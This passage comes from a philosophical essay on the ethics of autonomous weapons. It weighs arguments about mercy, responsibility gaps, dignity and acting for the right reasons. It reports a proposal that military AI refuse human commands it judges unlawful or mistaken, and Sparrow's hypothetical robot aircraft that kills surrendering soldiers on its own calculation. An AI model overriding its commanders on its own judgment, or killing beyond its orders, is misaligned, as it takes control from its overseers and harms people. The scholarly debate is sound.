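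Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, propose that military AI should reject a human command that is unlawful, and even a lawful one if it results from human error. The machine would check whether the person giving the order was acting from motives such as revenge or self-preservation. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake, though they mention that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet. Such a machine might prevent a massacre, but it would still kill a lawful target if a calm and well-informed commander ordered it to.

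In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, a 2026 essay for the University of Southern Denmark, Arthur Holland Michel argues that machine refusal weakens the user's agency, even if the practical consequences are the same as when a person deliberately obeys the law. His example is a weapon that will not destroy a target because many civilians are close by. The person who gave the order has not broken the law, but has not chosen to follow it either, because the machine intervened. Holland Michel calls this "some third thing", neither compliance nor noncompliance.

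Holland Michel's essay helps to explain why a robot's refusal would not satisfy Leveringhaus, who wants a person to keep the power to refuse. But he seems to exaggerate the loss. A commander who picks a weapon with this safeguard because he wants to obey the law is exercising his agency. And the civilians near the target have much more reason to care that the attack did not happen than about who or what prevented it.

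### High-altitude bombing and the power to override

Leveringhaus himself considers another objection, that modern weapons have already removed most of what he wants to protect. During NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999, bomber pilots flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs at the coordinates they had received and returned to base. They didn't see the people they were attacking, so they could not have noticed a man holding up his trousers.

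Leveringhaus replies that a pilot still has to decide whether to push the button, while an out-of-the-loop system removes human agency entirely once someone has deployed it. This is true, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. A pilot can refuse to bomb a set of coordinates and a commander can refuse to launch an autonomous weapon, but neither can respond to the particular person who will die. The pilot decides later, shortly before the bomb lands, when he may know more, but he cannot call the bomb back once he has released it. The argument is therefore strongest against robots that would replace infantry or drone operators, who can often see their targets, and weaker against robots that would replace bombers and long-range missiles.

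Leveringhaus accepts part of this. He says that if established weapons also make it hard to revise a decision to kill, they are more morally problematic than people commonly assume. He also grants that the operator of an on-the-loop system may in reality have only a "vanishingly small" ability to override it.

In 2014, Leveringhaus and Giacca asked for an override and called genuine out-of-the-loop systems "not desirable". They said that armies should not use autonomous weapons directly against people, and that designers should use automation to support human decisions, especially under stress, instead of replacing them. In the 2017 post, Leveringhaus wrote that the need for a chance to reconsider is a strong moral argument against developing or deploying weapons whose whole targeting process is automated.

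An override button does not give an operator the chance to refuse to kill if the operator has two seconds to press it or is watching forty robots at once. By Leveringhaus's reasoning, the operator would need to see the target and have time to think. That would reduce the speed that Arkin counts among a robot's advantages.

### How large the gains must be

In the abstract of his 2016 article, Leveringhaus wrote that the replacement of human agency with artificial agency "should be resisted". By 2022 he was saying that his argument "merely tries to raise the justificatory bar" for autonomous weapons. An army could be justified in using them, despite the loss of human agency, if they saved enough lives. The change may be mostly one of emphasis, since Shany and Shereshevsky cite the earlier article as an application of threshold deontology, the view that a moral constraint holds until respecting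 it would cause too much harm. They make a similar concession about their own argument, in case autonomous weapons dramatically outperform humans and considerably reduce suffering.

Leveringhaus has to concede this because he holds that an army violates no obligation to an enemy combatant by killing him with an autonomous weapon. He notes that if he had based his case on human dignity, non-consequentialist moral theories would forbid trading the loss against lives saved. Since he did not, the loss is one consideration among others, and a strong enough reason can override it.

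Leveringhaus says that the humanitarian gains from using robots "must be high", but he doesn't say how high. In the invented example, replacing the less disciplined soldiers with robots would save 29 civilians but kill ten more combatants. That gain seems high enough, because the civilians had a right not to be killed and, on Leveringhaus's own view, the ten combatants did not. His argument is stronger for the ordinary soldiers, where the robots would save only four civilians and still kill ten more combatants. A person could reasonably choose to keep the possibility of mercy even if four more civilians would die, particularly if that number was an untested forecast.

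## What other philosophers say is left to object to if robots comply better

Even if Arkin is right and robots come to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, several philosophers would still object to using them, though mostly not for Leveringhaus's reason. Unlike Leveringhaus, some think an army would wrong the enemy soldiers its robots killed, even if those soldiers were lawful targets.

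### Who answers for the deaths

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may be avenging other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face the charge when a robot does it.

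The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. A machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander took a risk by sending the aircraft, much as an artillery officer does when shells may land off target. But a weapon that really chooses its own targets differs from one that is merely inaccurate, and Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander. The machine itself cannot be punished if it cannot suffer. If it could suffer as people do, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it in a soldier's place would not prevent any suffering.

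Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. An army that ignores this treats its enemies "like vermin", and the relatives of the dead never learn who killed them or why. He accepts that an occasional accident may be nobody's fault, but he rules out weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, a problem later writers call a responsibility gap.

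Better compliance would reduce this problem but not remove it. If robots committed one unlawful killing where soldiers committed five, there might still be nobody to blame for that one. Sparrow wants someone to answer for lawful deaths too, but a gap in responsibility is harder to find there, because an officer ordered the robot to kill enemy soldiers and it did.

Leveringhaus thinks the argument too easily excuses the people who deploy the weapon. They know it may do things they cannot foresee, so they are responsible for the risk they impose on everyone nearby by using it. This is a good answer if they were reckless. But if they had tested the weapon well and the risk was reasonable, they may have done nothing wrong, and the surrendering soldiers would still be dead. Simpson and Müller accept that some mistaken killings will be nobody's fault. Sparrow could accept a few such killings, but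 not a weapon that made them normal.

Leveringhaus also points out that states can answer for harm when individuals cannot. The United States compensated the families of Afghan civilians after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage. But Bales could also be charged with murder, while in Sparrow's example there would be no one to charge and the families would get only compensation.

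Leveringhaus also replies that the right to kill may depend on the target and not on the killer. On this view, if a man has made himself liable to attack by posing an unjust threat, even someone who cannot be held responsible may be allowed to kill him. This may answer the objection for lawful targets, but not for civilians or for Sparrow's soldiers, who had surrendered.

Finally, Leveringhaus distinguishes blame for a past event from responsibility for supervising something in future. An army can assign supervision in advance, though he concedes that this works better for weapons with an operator on stand-by. Arkin's prototype does something similar with its "responsibility advisor", which Misselhorn (2024) describes in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*. It notifies operators that they are morally responsible for a mission and prompts them to accept this by entering their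 name and duty number. One person can call off an attack, but it takes two people to order an attack that the system has blocked.

Misselhorn doubts that anyone can take on responsibility by pushing a button. The operator may have only the information the system supplies, and few people can watch a screen for hours and then intervene within seconds. She also thinks it unfair to place all the responsibility on the operator when the programmers' algorithms largely determined what the robot did.

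Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that soldiers also commit crimes for which nobody is held responsible, so a gap in responsibility counts against robots only if it is larger than the existing one. This is persuasive if the purpose of holding people responsible is to deter crimes. It is less so if, as Sparrow says, an army owes it to each person it kills to hold someone responsible.

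Sparrow's argument may also not apply to the robots Arkin and Leveringhaus discuss. Sparrow had in mind future machines with something like beliefs, desires and values, and he wrote that existing "fire and forget" weapons raised no new ethical problem. A robot that only searches an area for the kind of target its programmer chose may be closer to those weapons than to the vengeful aircraft he imagined.

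### Whether sending a robot is disrespectful

Sparrow made a different argument in 2016, granting Arkin more than most critics do. He accepted that soldiers often behave badly and that robots might recognise military targets more reliably than people in some settings, such as submarine warfare and air-to-air combat. He wrote, in a sentence Heller quotes, that killing fewer noncombatants would make "a strong consequentialist case" for robots, meaning a case based on results.

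Sparrow does not think better results would settle whether using robots is ethical. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that people must treat even those they attack in war as persons, so that some human relationship between them survives. When a robot attacks, there seems to be no person on the attacking side to have that relationship. But Sparrow acknowledges that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know whom it will kill either. If the relationship can survive that, it can presumably survive the use of a robot.

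Sparrow therefore looks for the disrespect in the officer's choice of weapon. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead man no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow thinks the same is true of killing by robot. Most people feel that it shows contempt for human life, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to it. Because people share this understanding, he argues, sending a robot really is disrespectful, and a treaty should ban such weapons. He admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of these weapons might like.

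The survey only weakly supports a ban on robots that comply better than soldiers. People may dislike the idea because they expect the robots to kill the wrong people, which has nothing to do with respect. To test Sparrow's claim, researchers would have to ask people whether using robots would still be contemptuous if the robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. If people came to accept such robots, Sparrow would have much less to object to.

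Leveringhaus distrusts this kind of evidence. When António Guterres, then the UN Secretary-General, called autonomous weapons morally repugnant in 2019, Leveringhaus warned against relying on their "Yuck factor", since people can be disgusted by harmless things and not by harmful ones. He is also wary of appeals to dignity, which people use both for and against assisted suicide.

In his main reply to the dignity objection, Leveringhaus compares the robot with the mortar shell. He argues that if a death from the shell does not violate the dead man's dignity, neither does a robot's micro-choice. A critic could answer that the gunner at least knows what it is to have a life to lose. Leveringhaus doubts that NATO pilots at 15,000 feet over Kosovo had this foremost in mind. He agrees that a robot with a flamethrower would be repugnant, but he thinks the flames would make it so. In his view, either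 all the accepted ways of killing that resemble a robot's threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them do.

This seems too quick, because disrespect can come in degrees. Someone might think that high-altitude bombing is somewhat disrespectful and that sending a robot is worse, without becoming a pacifist. Leveringhaus defends his own argument in much the same way. He answers the objection that bombing also leaves little room for second thoughts by saying that established weapons may be more troubling than people assume. He doesn't explain why a defender of dignity can't give that answer too.

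Heller asks what the victims would prefer. Someone hit by a missile from far away cannot tell whether a person or a machine fired it. At close range, he thinks, many people would choose the more accurate killer, since a bullet through the heart is better than a slow death from a badly aimed one. He also takes an idea from the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh. A man killed by another human being may feel extra anguish because his killer could have taken pity on him and did not. This is awkward for Leveringhaus, since the possibility of mercy makes its refusal painful. But it hardly shows that people would give up the chance of being spared to avoid that pain.

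### Killing for no reason of one's own

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot act for the right reasons. According to Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, they also argued that nobody can turn moral reasoning into code. The claim about code matters less if robots do comply, but the claim about reasons still matters. A judge who convicts a guilty man because she dislikes his face reaches the right verdict but still does something wrong. Similarly, a robot might attack a lawful target without any grasp of why it may kill this man and not the farmer behind him.

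Purves, Jenkins and Strawser resist the reply that the reasons belong to the officer who sent the robot. In a passage quoted by Heller, they say that the weapon takes over a soldier's role because its purpose is "to make decisions about who should live or die". But if robots could be expected to cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, they think that might well override their objection.

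Robillard thinks that these three and Sparrow share a confused picture of a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. He says an autonomous weapon must be either the product of an institution, a set of human decisions in physical form, or a genuine agent. In the first case, deciding who is responsible for it is the familiar problem of assigning responsibility for what groups do. A genuine agent would bear responsibility itself and would also have rights or interests.

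Sparrow had already described a case that seems to fall in between. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders don't control, but they don't understand what they are doing well enough to deserve punishment as adults. This shows that someone can make a decision without being responsible for it. It is weaker evidence that a machine could do the same, because a child has a mind and interests, and Robillard could reply that a robot with a mind like a child's would have interests too.

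Misselhorn thinks even much simpler machines can be agents without being responsible for what they do. A chess program can beat the people who wrote it, so they can't have chosen its moves. She counts the program as an agent, and considers agency without responsibility the central mark of AI systems. But the programmers did decide that the program should try to win at chess, just as an officer decides that a robot should attack enemy soldiers. The example shows that a machine can choose how to carry out a task, but not that it has taken over the decision that matters morally.

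Leveringhaus does not need to take a side in this dispute. He agrees that the large decision to kill is the programmer's and that the machine makes only a micro-choice. He objects that no person can go back on the decision later, which would be true even if the machine decided nothing.

### Whether anyone has a duty to kill

Misselhorn's own objection is closer to his. She reads Leveringhaus's 2016 book as saying that the human ability to act otherwise has intrinsic value in matters of life and death, and asks whether that is true when killing is a duty. The book discusses a bank robber who has taken a hostage. Leveringhaus does not think it right to let the robber get away out of compassion, and treats shooting the robber as self-defence extended to another person. Misselhorn replies that people are free not to defend themselves, but may not be free to abandon a hostage. If soldiers had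 a similar duty to kill the enemy, she says, mercy would be a mistake and Leveringhaus's argument would fail.

Misselhorn therefore tries to show that there is no moral duty to kill in war. On her reading, Arkin thinks this duty exists when an attack is both permissible and militarily necessary, as when a robot has orders to engage enemy convoys. She answers that destroying one convoy hardly ever decides a war. She also objects that Arkin's military necessity has five levels, whereas a duty is strict and does not come in degrees. She concludes that, since nobody has a duty to kill, someone must decide whether to kill and take responsibility for the decision, and that it would be wrong to leave it to a machine.

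This argument has two difficulties. First, some soldiers probably do have a duty to kill, for example if shooting is the only way to stop gunmen from entering a hospital. Misselhorn's objection would not apply to a robot that guarded the hospital and fired only in that situation. Second, a programmer who sends a robot also makes an optional decision, because he was free not to send it. To show that this is not enough, Misselhorn needs a reason why somebody should be able to decide again when the target is in view, and Leveringhaus supplies that reason. She presents her argument as a deeper foundation for his, but it seems to depend on his at least as much.

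### Heller's charge that critics idealise soldiers

Heller thinks none of these objections should stop an army from using robots that comply better. He says real soldiers make terrible mistakes, and he accuses critics of imagining idealised ones. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion cannot prevent such deaths, because the soldier doesn't know he is shooting a civilian.

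He also questions whether sparing a lawful target is a good thing. His example, from Walzer, took place at Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. Some British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. They frightened him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was displeased because the man's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German may have gone on to murder prisoners or Jews.

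The charge of idealising soldiers misses Leveringhaus's argument, which depends only on soldiers showing mercy occasionally. A soldier who spares a man may still be tired, prejudiced and wrong about nearly everything else. Leveringhaus also does not say that mercy is always right. Heller himself quotes him as saying that it may be inappropriate towards a genocidal militia about to commit a massacre.

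Heller's facts matter more in weighing the loss. Leveringhaus now accepts that saving enough lives could justify using robots, so he has to count the misidentified civilians against the men whom soldiers spare. He says mercy is unlikely to stop an army from functioning. Heller replies that this holds only while mercy is rare, since an army whose soldiers often refused to shoot would lose, perhaps to an aggressor. Mercy too rare to affect the war also saves few lives, so if Heller is right, Leveringhaus would have to say that the chance to reconsider has value beyond the number of people it saves.

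In a May 2025 reply in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Schwarz and Renic deny that the critics' case depends on soldiers being good, or even mostly good. They say it matters that a machine has no sense of what a life is worth or of the horror of a violent death, however flawed the soldier it replaces. They accuse Heller of idealising the machine. He had supported his optimism about target recognition with one company's figure of 94.78% accuracy at sorting photographs of consumer goods and a promotional video for a system that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls.

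Those are good reasons to doubt that robots will comply better, but they don't explain what would be wrong with robots that did. Heller (2025) presses this point in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He says his optimism is a prediction that could prove false, and that if robots cannot comply better he will gladly join the campaign against them. He suspects that Schwarz and Renic are really relying on the argument that only humans can choose not to kill, which he attributes to Leveringhaus among others. He repeats in reply that sparing lawful targets is more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it. That is also a prediction, and he has much less evidence for it. Anzio shows that mercy can be dangerous, but nobody knows what the German did next.

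Bo (2025) contributed *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* to the same symposium. According to Heller, she thinks comparing robots with soldiers is an oversimplification, because many states are choosing to use the two together. Heller partly agrees, but he advises keeping humans in the loop when the weapon is unreliable and taking them out when it is reliable. Leveringhaus would want a person in the loop in both cases, and more so if the weapon were aimed at people.

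### An objection that gives the target no complaint

Leveringhaus rejects the responsibility gap and the appeal to dignity, but his own argument gives a combatant killed by a robot less ground for complaint than either. For Sparrow, an army owes its enemies respect and someone who can answer for their deaths. If it kills a man with a robot that provides neither, his family can complain that the army wronged him. On Leveringhaus's account they cannot, because a combatant has no right to be spared by the other side, or even to have it send someone who might spare him.

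This protects Leveringhaus from some of the usual replies. Heller can point out that artillery treats its victims no better than robots would, but Leveringhaus never said that robots treat them worse than they deserve. However, his objection is easier to outweigh than one based on dignity.

The view closest to Leveringhaus's is that of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who also let a large enough saving of lives override their objection. They would differ from him over a soldier who kills only lawful targets but does so out of hatred. If what matters is acting for the right reasons, as they argue, this soldier may be no better than a robot. Leveringhaus would still have some reason to prefer the soldier, because even a man full of hatred might see someone holding up his trousers and not fire.
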